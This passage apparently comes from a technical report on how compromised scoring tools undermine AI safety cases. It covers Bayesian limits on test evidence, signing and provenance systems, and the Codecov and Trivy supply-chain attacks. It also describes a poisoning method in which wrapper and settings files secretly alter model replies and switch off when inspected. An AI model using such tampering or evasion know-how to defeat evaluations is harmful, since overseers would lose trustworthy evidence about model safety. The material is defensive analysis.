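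In that example, the expert starts 99.6% confident, sees 17,921 tests without a failure and ends up 66.8% confident. A system built to a correct specification would typically fail about four times in 10,000, which is well within the claim, so a working oracle should have caught about seven failures. Since it caught none, the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert's confidence falls because a wrong oracle usually accompanies a wrong specification, and therefore a worse system.

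Littlewood and Wright found such cases by numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. They also prove that passing a test cannot lower confidence in the claim that a system *never* fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass. This result seldom applies to AI evaluations, since a harmless model may solve a few exercises by luck.

One easy precaution that follows from the model is to run the tool on a system known to be unsafe. If that system fails, evaluators can rule out a tool that passes everything, but not one that somebody has altered to favour a particular system.

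### A second tool

Using separately built tools raises the limit on how much repeated passes can show. If two tools each have a *q* of 0.1 and both report a pass, their ratios multiply to 6.6 × 6.6, or about 43, compared with 8.9 for two passes on a single tool. The limit rises from 10 to 100.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the definition of conditional probability to show why a second piece of evidence adds most when the first gives little reason to expect it. For a claim *C* and two pieces of evidence, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>:

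$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

After one pass, the evaluator in the example is 87% confident that the system is safe. Another pass on the same tool, which was 92% likely, raises that confidence only to 90%, while a pass on the second tool, which was 85% likely, raises it to 98%. The small difference between 92% and 85% matters because it comes almost entirely from cases in which the system is unsafe and the first tool was compromised.

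Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two tools' compromises and errors are independent of each other, given whether the system is safe. A shared component breaks this assumption. Suppose that both tools use the same model client library, which has a 5% chance of being compromised in a way that makes both report a pass, and that each tool's own risks bring its total back to 10%. Taken alone, each tool is as trustworthy as before, but the two passes are now worth about 15 instead of 43. The new limit is 20, one over the probability that the shared library is compromised. If all of the risk came from the library, running the second tool would add no more evidence than running the first one again.

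Littlewood and Wright studied this kind of dependence between a testing leg and a verification leg, which checks the system against its specification. With one set of beliefs, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim and the two together leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%. With another set, adding the verification leg reduces confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, even though that leg would raise confidence on its own, because its success is partly a sign that the specification was too lax to catch anything. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in the second example look unrealistic, so it is better treated as a warning about how confidence from the two legs combines than as a forecast.

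### Tool integrity as an eighth part

A safety case combines many judgements, and small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues worked this out for a fragment of the cyber safety case, about whether a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The fragment depends on seven separate judgements: how well the evidence supports each of three claims, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that joins them. If all seven are independent and equally probable, 95% confidence in the whole requires

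$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.993$$

Their other method, the *sum of doubts*, adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 1. It doesn't need independence. It gives 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* is again about 99.3%.

Adding an eighth part, the claim that the test tools were the intended ones, with 95% confidence lowers the total from 95% to about 90%, whether we multiply the confidences (0.95 × 0.95) or add the doubts. If the eighth part stays at 95%, the total can return to 95% only if the other seven all become certain. If all eight parts had equal confidence, each would need about 99.4% for the total to reach 95%.

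The eighth part has a precedent in Bloomfield and Rushby, who attach a side-claim to each piece of test evidence. The argument for that side-claim must show that the tested artifact is the real one and that the oracle and any measurement harness are trustworthy. They let assessors judge the side-claim separately or as part of judging the evidence, but doing both would count the same doubt twice.

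The 90% is the probability that every step of the argument holds, not that the system is safe, since an altered tool doesn't make a system dangerous. Reporting this figure also gives developers a reason to leave their tools out of the argument. A developer who never mentions the tools reports 95%, while one who examines them and admits a small doubt reports 90%, although the first developer's tools may well be worse. Barrett and colleagues note that thorough cases tend to score lower for this reason, and that Bloomfield and Rushby allow a manual increase to compensate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) has since introduced a method that treats subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

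### The objection that nobody knows *q*

All these results depend on the probability that a scorer has been altered. Evaluators have no record of how often this happens, so a figure such as 0.01 may be little more than a guess. Safety engineers tend to distrust such figures. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Barrett et al., 2024), 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mostly advise against putting numbers on the probabilities in a confirmation measure, though they find "what if" experiments with a range of values enlightening.

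Such an experiment is enough here, because the point at which more testing stops helping barely depends on *q*. The values below again use *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05.

| *q* | Ratio after one pass | Highest ratio from repeated passes | Limit for any test (1/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 8.9, after 2 passes | 10 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 85, after 3 passes | 100 |
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 810, after 4 passes | 1,000 |
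| 0.0001 | 19.0 | 7,700, after 5 passes | 10,000 |

Two evaluators whose estimates of *q* differ by a factor of a thousand could still agree that a sixth straight pass on the same tool is a waste of money, though they would disagree about how much evidence the first five provided.

The limit can also be used to work back from the required strength of evidence to the largest acceptable *q*, which takes only an upper bound on *q*. If a decision requires evidence with a ratio of 1,000, somebody has to argue that the chance of a compromised tool, given an unsafe system, is at most one in 1,000. It is hard to see how anyone could argue this for a scorer that arrived unsigned and whose digest nobody recorded.

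## How signing and provenance systems work: Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA

The scorer on the invented defeater card reached the test machine as a package labelled 1.4, with no signature and no recorded digest. Suppose its publisher takes more care with version 1.5. The source code is in a repository, `eval-lab/flag-scorer`, on GitHub, which stores code and runs builds. Two reviewers approve one *commit*, a saved snapshot of the code whose identifier is a digest. GitHub's build service turns that commit into a package, the Python Package Index (PyPI) distributes it, and an evaluator installs it on the test machine.

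Three open systems cover parts of this route. Sigstore links the package to the account or build process that signed it. in-toto provides a format for signed statements about the package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it would be to fake a statement about the build. None of them stops a bad package until someone has specified what the right one should look like.

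### Signing without a key to keep

A publisher who signs in the traditional way creates one key pair and uses it for years. Sigstore notes that users need to get the public key from a place where an attacker can't swap it, and that if the private key is stolen, the publisher has to convince them that the replacement key is genuine. Until then, the thief can sign altered scorers that pass every signature check.

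Sigstore's usual method, "keyless" signing, still uses a key pair, but only briefly. The steps come from Sigstore's documentation and from Sigstore's *Security model*:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk.
2. It obtains an identity token, a statement from a login provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub about who is logged in. If a build service is signing, the token identifies the repository, the file of build instructions (the *workflow*) and the branch or release tag.
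3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to the public key. Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs the package while the certificate is valid.
5. It sends the package's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public append-only record. Rekor adds a timestamp.
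6. The program discards the private key, and the certificate expires.

The evaluator's software later computes the digest of the downloaded package and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that Rekor's timestamp falls within the certificate's short validity period. Because of the timestamp, the signer does not have to guard the private key after the certificate expires. Someone who stole the key after that could still make signatures, but could not get a log entry dated before the expiry.

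Rekor keeps its entries in a *Merkle tree*. It computes a digest of each entry, then combines the digests in pairs, level by level, until one root digest is left:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the bars mean that one digest follows the other. Changing an old entry would change every digest above it, including the root, which Rekor signs periodically. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the evaluator's software uses these digests to recompute the root. The proof needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* digests for *n* entries, or about 30 for a billion.

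The mathematics makes tampering detectable, but only if somebody checks for it. Sigstore acknowledges that misconduct by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs, and that Rekor's operator could fake timestamps much more easily over short periods than over long ones. Publishers also have to watch for certificates they did not request, because Fulcio doesn't do this for them.

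Keyless signing therefore moves the main risk from the key to the account. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account, or inserts code into the release workflow, can get a genuine certificate for a malicious release. Unlike someone who steals a long-lived key, this attacker can sign only while the access lasts and leaves a public record of each signature.

### What a signed statement contains

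A signature alone shows only who signed a file, while an in-toto attestation also records what the signer is claiming about it. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines four fields, shown here with invented entries for the scorer.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | Version of the statement format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| `subject` | The files that the statement is about | Name: flag-scorer 1.5. SHA-256 digest: 9f3c… |
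| `predicateType` | The kind of statement | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| `predicate` | The content | GitHub's build service built this file from the approved commit of `eval-lab/flag-scorer`, using the release workflow |

A signed envelope wraps the whole statement. Software matches a statement to a file only by digest, so the name is just a label. A subject can carry digests from several hash functions, and a match on any of them counts, so the evaluator has to decide which functions to accept. Accepting MD5 would remove much of the protection, because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest.

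Other kinds of statement use the same four fields with a different predicate. The predicate for test results is still at version 0.1, but tools support it. Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists it among the predicates the company's product can produce, and pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026) documents a program that generates it from ordinary test reports. According to a code listing on pkg.go.dev, the predicate's fields are an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings.

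An evaluator could use this format to record the earlier result of 3 exercises out of 40, but the predicate has no field for a score. The evaluator would have to list three exercises as passed and 37 as failed, and readers would have to count them. The overall result must be "passed", "warned" or "failed", so someone has to decide whether "passed" means that the model solved the exercises or that it stayed below the danger threshold. The subject could be the digest of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but outsiders who use the model through an internet service can't compute that digest because they don't have the file.

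The scorer, the prompts and the settings belong under configuration. Each entry needs only one of three things: an address, a digest or the content. An entry with only an address is valid, but it doesn't establish what was at that address on the day of the test, so an evaluator should insist on digests. Even with digests, the signature shows who reported the 3 but not that the listed scorer calculated it.

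### How hard the build record is to fake

A publisher who builds software on a laptop can write anything in its provenance statement. SLSA, now at version 1.2, addresses this by considering who wrote the statement and how easily someone could have tampered with it. Its *Build* overview defines four levels on this basis.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
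| L0 | None | Nothing | Any change |
| L1 | The build platform automatically records who built the package, how, and from what | Honest mistakes, such as building from a commit that is not in the official repository | Anyone can forge the record, which may be unsigned |
| L2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record itself | Changes to the package or record after the build | Tampering during the build |
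| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by other customers, project insiders or holders of stolen credentials | Compromise of the platform itself |

The step from L2 to L3 matters because a build runs other people's code, such as a plugin for packaging the scorer's files. On an L2 platform, a malicious plugin might be able to read the platform's signing key and sign a false record linking the approved commit to a package containing different code. It might also tamper with the next build. L3 requires strong controls to prevent both attacks.

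SLSA rates forging provenance at L3 as beyond most adversaries, but this rating does not cover malicious administrators of the build platform. Higher SLSA levels would make an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where intruders planted code in the build platform, harder but not impossible. An evaluator who accepts an L3 record is still trusting whoever runs the build platform, such as GitHub.

The build levels also don't show whether anyone read the code. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate Source track for that. Its first level requires version control, its second a reliable history with signed records of each change, and its third continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. At the fourth level, two trusted people must review every change to protected branches. This would stop a lone insider from loosening the scorer's threshold, but it would not prevent the failure that worried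 the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, in which people approve a small change because they trust the AI model that wrote it.

A package's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies. Version 1.5 of the scorer could reach L3 while loading a model client library that has no provenance, and that library could truncate every reply. SLSA suggests checking dependencies one by one as far as practical, but notes that the checking has to stop somewhere, since every compiler was built with an earlier one.

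### A policy for the test machine

Moore (2021) points out in *Santa's signatures part 1* that anyone can sign a holiday card as "Santa Claus". Sigstore has a related problem, because anyone can open a GitHub account and sign files through its public service. If an attacker replaces the scorer with another program and signs it from their own account, the certificate is genuine, the log entry exists and the digest matches. Only the identity in the certificate is wrong, and the evaluator's software can't detect that unless it is configured with the expected identity.

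Sigstore's guide for end users tells them to specify the Sigstore service, the identity provider and the identity. SLSA adds the builder, the source repository and the build parameters. For the scorer, the combined policy might look like this:

| Item | Expected value | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore service | The public one | A certificate from a service with careless identity checks |
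| Identity provider | GitHub's build service | A signature made from a personal account |
| Signing identity | The release workflow of `eval-lab/flag-scorer`, at tag v1.5 | A signature from an attacker's repository |
| Builder | GitHub's build service, if the evaluator trusts it at L3 | A package built on somebody's laptop |
| Source | `eval-lab/flag-scorer`, at the approved commit | An unofficial copy, or code that nobody reviewed |
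| Build parameters | None beyond the workflow file | An added option that switches off part of the scorer |
| Package digest | The value recorded at approval | Any other file |

The machine should refuse to install or run the scorer if any row fails. SLSA recommends it also reject build parameters the policy doesn't recognise.

Small differences in a policy's wording can change which signatures it accepts. The worked example in Sigstore's guide, for a Java library, accepts any identity that begins with the right repository's address. That pattern covers every workflow on every branch, so a contributor with permission to add a workflow to a side branch could produce a signature that passes. A policy that doesn't specify the commit would also accept version 1.6 on the day of its release, before any reviewer had opened it.

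The last of the policy's seven rows, the digest, is enough to identify the file. The other six give the evaluator a reason to trust that digest, because they connect the package to the reviewed source. This avoids a rebuild but requires trusting the builder. An evaluator can check all seven rows once, when approving the package, and then compare only the digest at the start of each run.

The expected values must come from a trusted source. SLSA's simplest option is to accept the first version as it is and raise an alert when a later version's values differ, which doesn't help if the first version was bad. Publishers can also announce the right values. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises them to post the signer's identity where only trusted people can edit it, as the Python Software Foundation does with its table of who signs each release of Python. The same page says that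 if projects sign and nobody verifies, "we are no closer to our goal". In the earlier calculation, an unchecked signature does not change *q*, the probability that the tool is compromised.

### Attestations on PyPI

PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations in November 2024, when projects had already published more than 20,000 of them. It had previously removed PGP signatures, an older system in which publishers look after their own keys. Attestations are convenient mostly because of Trusted Publishing, a feature that lets a project's build service upload releases to PyPI. Trusted Publishing already uses the kind of identity token that Sigstore needs, so attestations could be made the default for projects that use it with the standard GitHub upload tool. Trail of Bits, the security company that worked with PyPI on attestations, told existing users of Trusted Publishing that they probably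 wouldn't have to change anything (*Attestations*, 2024).

When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a project on PyPI, responders could trace the malicious activity because the project used Trusted Publishing and attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Attestations can also warn users before they install a malicious release. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses a project whose attackers uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. Python's lock file, which pins the packages that a program installs, can also record attestation data. If the project had used attestations, people whose lock files recorded this data would have noticed something odd about the new releases.

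Usage is growing from a low base. PyPI (2025) reports that users uploaded 377,000 files in October 2025, up from 241,000 in February 2024, and that the share uploaded through Trusted Publishing also rose. By 2026 more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. That is about 7% at most of the more than 670,000 packages PyPI lists. This figure is a poor guide to what people install, because PyPI includes many abandoned projects. It also counts projects that use Trusted Publishing without attestations. In 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk describes trusted publishing and provenance as becoming "table stakes" across the main package registries.

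These figures measure publishing. What matters to an evaluator is how many people check an attestation before they install a package, which the figures don't cover.

### Whether signing is worth the trouble

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are useful even if a registry such as PyPI checks who uploads each package, keeps audit logs and sends files over encrypted connections, because those protections don't extend beyond the registry. Companies keep their own copies of packages, volunteers run public mirrors, and people carry files on removable drives into networks with no internet connection.

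They argue that signing matters more when a user has to trust more parties. If the only parties are a producer and a user who already know each other, signing is optional for routine transfers. If a registry sits between them, they rate signing between optional and important. If the software also passes through a mirror or cache, they rate it important, because the user can no longer rely on the registry's controls. Laboratories that test hacking ability have good reason to keep their machines offline, so their scorers fall into this last group.

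Package registries can be compromised too. In 2013, attackers broke into RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, and its staff had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016, a bug there would have let someone replace certain uploaded files.

Kalu and Davis acknowledge that signing takes effort and that adoption has been uneven, partly because it needs work from both publishers and users. Keyless signing has removed much of the publishers' work, but most of the users' work remains. Someone has to write a policy like the one above for every package that matters, and update it whenever a project renames its repository or moves to another build service. An evaluation framework can depend on many packages, and people will switch off a check that keeps failing for harmless reasons.

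SLSA allows evaluators to rely on others to check provenance. A registry can check it when a publisher uploads a package, or an independent monitor can check many packages and publish its findings. A verifier can also issue a signed summary of its checks for others to use. The evaluator then has fewer policies to write but must trust one more party. If attackers control the registry, the registry's own checks give no protection.

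Their paper is a position piece that models who trusts whom but reports no measurements. It defines signing broadly enough to include a publisher's list of digests, provided users get the list through a channel that the publisher controls and they can authenticate. A small team that records a digest at review and carries it securely to the test machine therefore already does much of what the paper argues for. Signatures are more valuable when an outside reviewer or a regulator has to check the scorer a year later without taking the team's word for the digest.

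### What the signature doesn't cover

A test result depends on the model as well as the scorer, and an evaluator who has the model's weights can sign those too. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model is usually a folder of many files, so the tool computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. A developer who used different models for different benchmarks, as Yann LeCun described at Meta, would then have to report different digests.

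Weights don't determine a model's replies by themselves, however. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left the model alone and altered only two text files around it. One was the *wrapper*, the code that builds the prompt and processes the reply, and the other held settings. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained two stored values, *a* and *h*. The wrapper changed the model's reply only when both of these were true:

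$$\text{HMAC}_k(\text{marker}) = a \quad \text{and} \quad \text{SHA256}(N(W)) = h$$

HMAC is a digest that requires a secret key, *k*. *W* is the text of the wrapper, and *N* removes comments and irrelevant spacing. Someone who scans the settings file finds two meaningless strings, and the two files have an effect only when combined. The second condition makes the trick harder to investigate, because any real edit to the wrapper changes its digest and turns the alteration off. An investigator who added a line to log the wrapper's behavior would therefore see normal replies.

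Arif and colleagues tried the method on fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models and examined defences, including signing with Sigstore. They conclude that wrappers and settings are under-protected. Signing the weights, or the container that holds the program, does not protect the model's behaviour if the files that shape its replies are unsigned.

The attack works only if the secret key is on the machine, for instance in an environment variable, and a stranger who merely downloaded the files would not have it. The method is therefore better suited to an insider who helps run the system, possibly someone on an evaluation team. Signing the wrapper would expose a third party who took a trusted project's files, changed the wrapper and uploaded them again, but it wouldn't help if the insider were also the approved signer.

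An evaluation can go wrong in this way without a hidden marker. SecEval's five-token limit was a single setting, and a similar change in an unsigned settings file could still bring a score close to zero even if the weights and scorer were signed and verified. The evaluator's approval should therefore cover the question file, the prompt templates, the sampling settings and reply limit, the rules for matching and combining answers, and the sandbox's resource limits. OpenSSF's tool covers any of these that are in the model's folder, unless the signer excludes them, but an evaluator's own prompts and scoring rules are usually stored elsewhere.

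SLSA advises keeping build instructions in a file in the source repository, so that the commit identifies them, instead of passing them in separately for each build. This advice also works well for evaluation settings. But evaluators often override such files from the command line or through environment variables, and then the file's digest still matches while the test runs with other values. To catch this, the harness would have to write out the final settings after applying all overrides, compute their digest and compare it with the approved one before sending the first question.

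## Two testing tools altered at the source: Codecov in 2021 and Trivy in 2026

Codecov is a service that measures *test coverage*, the share of a program's code that its tests run. In 2021 a customer discovered a two-month attack on it by comparing two digests. In 2026 attackers altered Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known security flaws, and the same comparison would not have detected the malicious release. Neither tool tests AI models, but a safety case might cite their results as evidence about the software around a model. Users often ran both tools from scripts that fetched a fresh copy each time.

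### Codecov's upload script

Many software projects use *continuous integration* (CI), a service that runs the project's tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. Codecov's customers added a line to their CI instructions that downloaded and ran a short script, the Bash Uploader. The script collected the coverage reports and sent them to Codecov.

According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), an attacker repeatedly altered the script between 31 January and 1 April 2021, and customers could download the altered version during 108 periods. It contained one extra command, which sent the address of the customer's code repository and all the environment variables to the attacker's server. CI systems commonly keep passwords and access keys in those variables. The command had a half-second timeout and ignored errors, so the upload continued as usual.

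On the morning of 1 April, a customer computed the digest of the downloaded script and found that it differed from the one on GitHub. Codecov repaired the script that day and notified affected customers on 15 April. CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives the same dates.

The check worked because the script and its digest were in different places. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the attacker found a key in one of the company's public software images and that this key gave access to the cloud storage holding the script. The key did not give access to GitHub, where the digest was. But a customer who checked between two of the 108 periods would have seen a match and might have stopped checking.

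Two months passed before anyone reported a mismatch, so very few customers can have been comparing digests. Codecov admits that it had never properly documented how to do so. The usual one-line instruction also downloaded and ran the script without saving a file to check. Hu (2021), in *Validating the Bash Script on CI*, gives replacement instructions that need six lines before the script runs. Experienced programmers also skipped the check. Four weeks after the discovery, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that the Python language's own CI was still running the script without validating it.

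A customer following Hu's instructions reads the version number from the downloaded script and then fetches the digest for that version, so an attacker could substitute an old but genuine release without causing a mismatch. Pinning the digest of a reviewed copy would prevent this, but the customer's CI would then stop whenever Codecov released an update, which Hu says happened constantly.

Codecov changed how it distributes the tool so that customers have less to do. It replaced the script with a signed program that has a published digest, and set up alerts for any change to the stored script while phasing it out. Its GitHub Action now uses a local copy of the script that Codecov has already validated.

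Codecov is confident that the extra command was the attacker's only change. If so, the altered script did not make the coverage figures from those two months wrong. Customers who didn't keep a copy of the script they ran have to rely on Codecov's account.

### Trivy's second break-in

Codecov's post-mortem mentioned Sigstore, then new, as a promising way to sign software, and by 2026 Trivy's developers were using it for every release. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, and its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub automation and stole an access token.

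The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. The attacker returned on 19 March and attacked again on 22 March, after the first clean-up.

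The advisory gives these exposure windows, in UTC:

| What the attacker published or changed | From | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trivy program, version 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| All 7 version tags of `setup-trivy` | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | About 4 hours |
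| Container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |

The two middle rows concern GitHub *actions*, ready-made steps that a project can add to its automated workflow. `setup-trivy` installs the scanner and `trivy-action` runs it. All the altered components stole passwords and keys from the machines they ran on. A comment in the malicious code named a criminal group, TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members in August over attacks that compromised more than 1,000 organisations.

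### Tags and pinned commits

A GitHub workflow can refer to an action by a version tag, such as `0.33.0`, or by a commit's digest, which always identifies the same code. A tag is a label that points to a commit, and anyone with enough access to the repository can move it to another commit. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub fetches whatever commit the tag points to.

Burckhardt (2026), in *Trivy Under Attack Again*, describes how the attacker used this difference. For each tag, the attacker took the newest version of `trivy-action`, replaced one file with a malicious one, and copied the author, dates and message of the commit that the tag had pointed to before. Then the attacker moved the tag. More than 10,000 workflow files on GitHub referred to this action, and those that used a redirected tag began fetching the malicious code without anyone editing them. (Burckhardt counted 75 redirected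 tags out of 76, one fewer than the advisory.)

The method also made the version records wrong. Every redirected tag led to the newest code plus the malicious file. A project that asked for version 0.18.0 therefore got that code instead of the real 0.18.0 or an altered copy of it, but its records would still list 0.18.0.

Workflows pinned to a safe commit were protected, with an exception that an evaluator could easily miss. Before 9 April 2025, `trivy-action` referred to `setup-trivy` by tag, so pinning `trivy-action` to a commit did not pin `setup-trivy`. A project pinned to a commit from before that date got a clean `trivy-action`, which could then fetch a malicious `setup-trivy`.

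Automatic updates can also undo a pin. Sharma's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) reports that k8gb, an open-source project, used a program that proposes newer digests. During the attack, the program proposed the digest of a malicious commit, and the project's workflow ran that commit. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* advises reviewers to be suspicious when an update changes the digest but not the version tag, since this is how a moved tag appears to the user.

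The attacker also used pinning to hide malicious code. One forged commit in Trivy's own repository pinned a standard GitHub action to a digest, which looks like good practice, but the digest belonged to a malicious commit. Proulx (2026) concludes in *20 Days Later* that pinning helps only if somebody has verified the commit.

One `trivy-action` tag, 0.35.0, was not redirected. GitHub's advisory attributes this to *immutable releases*, a setting that prevents a release's tag and files from changing after publication, which the Trivy team had switched on two weeks earlier. The Eclipse Foundation treats this as the best evidence that maintainers should use the setting. Burckhardt instead suggests that the attacker's program probably skipped the tag because it already pointed to the commit that the attacker was using as a base for the forgeries. If that is right, nobody tried to move the tag,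 so it shows little about whether the setting works. GitHub's website also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected tags, perhaps because the attacker had published them as immutable releases after moving them.

### Was the malicious release signed?

For version 0.69.4 of the program, the attacker didn't need to forge anything that users would check. Proulx reconstructs the steps:

1. The attacker made a commit that changed two files of build instructions and left the scanner's source code alone. It replaced the step that fetches the source with a lookalike, and turned off a validation step.
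2. The attacker gave this commit the tag v0.69.4, which started the project's official release workflow.
3. The lookalike step downloaded malicious source files from a website whose address was a misspelling of Aqua Security's.
4. The workflow compiled the program and published it through the usual channels, with checksums.

According to Trivy's *Signature Verification*, the project signs all its programs and container images with Sigstore. Users are told to check that a program was signed by the release workflow at the matching release tag. That workflow built the malicious version at that tag. The advisory's list of malicious container files also includes one labelled as the signature for 0.69.4. The malicious version's signatures therefore very probably passed the documented check, although the advisory doesn't confirm this.

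Aqua Security lists provenance attestations among the measures it is adding for future releases, which suggests that Trivy 0.69.4 had none. An accurate build record would have listed the official repository, the official workflow and the attacker's commit, so it would have helped only users whose policy specified an approved commit. The Eclipse Foundation warns that an attestation from a compromised workflow accurately records a compromised build.

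| Check on version 0.69.4 | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with the published checksum | Match | The same workflow produced both |
| Check that the release workflow signed it | Pass | The release workflow did build it |
| Check the signing date | Looks normal until the attack is known | Only then does 19 March become a warning |
| Compare the source commit with the reviewed one | Mismatch | Nobody had approved the attacker's commit |
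| Read the scanner's source at that tag | Nothing suspicious | The malicious files arrived during the build |
| Build the program from that source | A clean program, different from the release | The lookalike step ran only in the official workflow |

The two cases differ most in the first row. Trivy's attacker controlled the workflow that produced both the file and its digest, while Codecov's attacker controlled the file but not the digest. The last row covers Homebrew, a service that distributes software for Macs. Homebrew compiled version 0.69.4 from source. Proulx initially reported that Homebrew's copies were malicious but later corrected this.

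The advisory now tells users of Trivy 0.69.2 to verify the signature and then check that it is dated before 19 March. The date check helps users sort old downloads, but it couldn't have warned anyone on 19 March itself.

Signature checks would probably have worked better against the other altered components. The attacker used separately stolen credentials to upload the container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub, a public registry, with no matching release on GitHub. Users who required a signature from Trivy's workflow would probably have rejected them. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* argues that signature checks are no longer sufficient because the malicious code was in "trusted, signed actions". That argument fits the program better than the actions, because Burckhardt and Aqua Security both found that the forged commits behind the `trivy-action` tags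 were unsigned, whereas GitHub had signed the originals. Anyone who looked could see that the signatures were missing, but the workflows ran anyway.

Trivy's packages for some Linux systems use an older kind of signature, made with a long-lived private key from 2019. Proulx found that the release workflow wrote this key to disk during the build, so the malicious step could read it.

### A normal report from an altered scanner

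The malicious file in `trivy-action` was 204 lines long. Lines 4 to 105 stole credentials, and lines 106 to 204 were the real scanning code. Burckhardt notes that the scan ran as usual after the theft, so users saw the output they expected. The malicious version of the Trivy program started the real scanner and the malicious code at the same time.

Suppose an evaluation team scanned its sandbox at 19:30 UTC on 19 March, got a report of no serious flaws, and cited it in a safety case as evidence that a model couldn't break out. Based on what is known about the malicious code, the report was probably correct. Reading it more carefully or comparing it with the previous day's report wouldn't have revealed anything wrong. The attack still undermines the report, because whoever controlled the scanner that day could have made it hide a flaw.

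Unlike the compromised tool in the earlier calculation, which passed every system, the altered Trivy apparently passed and failed the same software as the real one, so its reports still carried information. But the team could learn this only after other people had analyzed the malicious code.

Unexpected network traffic helped reveal the attack. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a monitoring tool that records which internet addresses each step of a workflow normally contacts. The tool flagged connections to the misspelled address because earlier runs had never contacted it. This method depends on the attacker sending something out, which a scanner altered to omit one flaw from its report would not need to do.

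### Which results to rerun

A team first has to find out which runs used altered code. For the actions, each run's log records the commit that GitHub fetched, even if the workflow specified a tag. Sharma's company used these logs to examine 767 well-known public repositories that used the two actions, and found at least one compromised run in 45 of them. A run's result can stand if the log shows a safe commit, unless the run got a malicious program or nested action some other way. The log search doesn't cover projects that downloaded the Trivy program directly, so their teams have to look for version 0.69.4 and for traffic to the attacker's address.

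The official windows are a starting point for this search, but they cover only the hours when altered components could be downloaded from the official sources. Someone who installed version 0.69.4 at 20:00 on 19 March could still have been running it a week later, and copies may remain in caches, according to the advisory. The published times also differ slightly. Proulx recorded seven releases of `setup-trivy` shortly after 22:00 on 19 March, about twenty minutes after the advisory's window closes. Searching a day or two beyond each end of the windows takes little extra work.

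If a safety argument depends on a Trivy report from an affected run, that report needs replacing. The team should scan the same software again, identified by its digest, using a verified version of Trivy on a clean machine. If the results agree, the safety case can cite the new report and no longer depends on the altered scanner. A different result doesn't prove tampering, because a scan in April may list flaws that nobody knew about in March.

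Several companies analysed the malicious code and found only theft, so a team that kept the malicious file and can match its digest to the one Burckhardt published could reasonably skip a new scan. Most teams probably have no copy. They would have to assume that they ran the same code the researchers analysed, and a new scan usually takes less work than defending that assumption.

Other tests on the same machine may need rerunning too. On GitHub's own Linux machines, part of the malicious code ran with administrator rights, so it could have changed any later test in the same job, or the saved output of an earlier one. The analyses give no sign that it did. That may be enough for a routine test, but a test that decides whether a developer may release a model deserves a rerun. If the test was an AI evaluation that took weeks, rescoring transcripts stored elsewhere would take less work, though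 it would be only a partial check.

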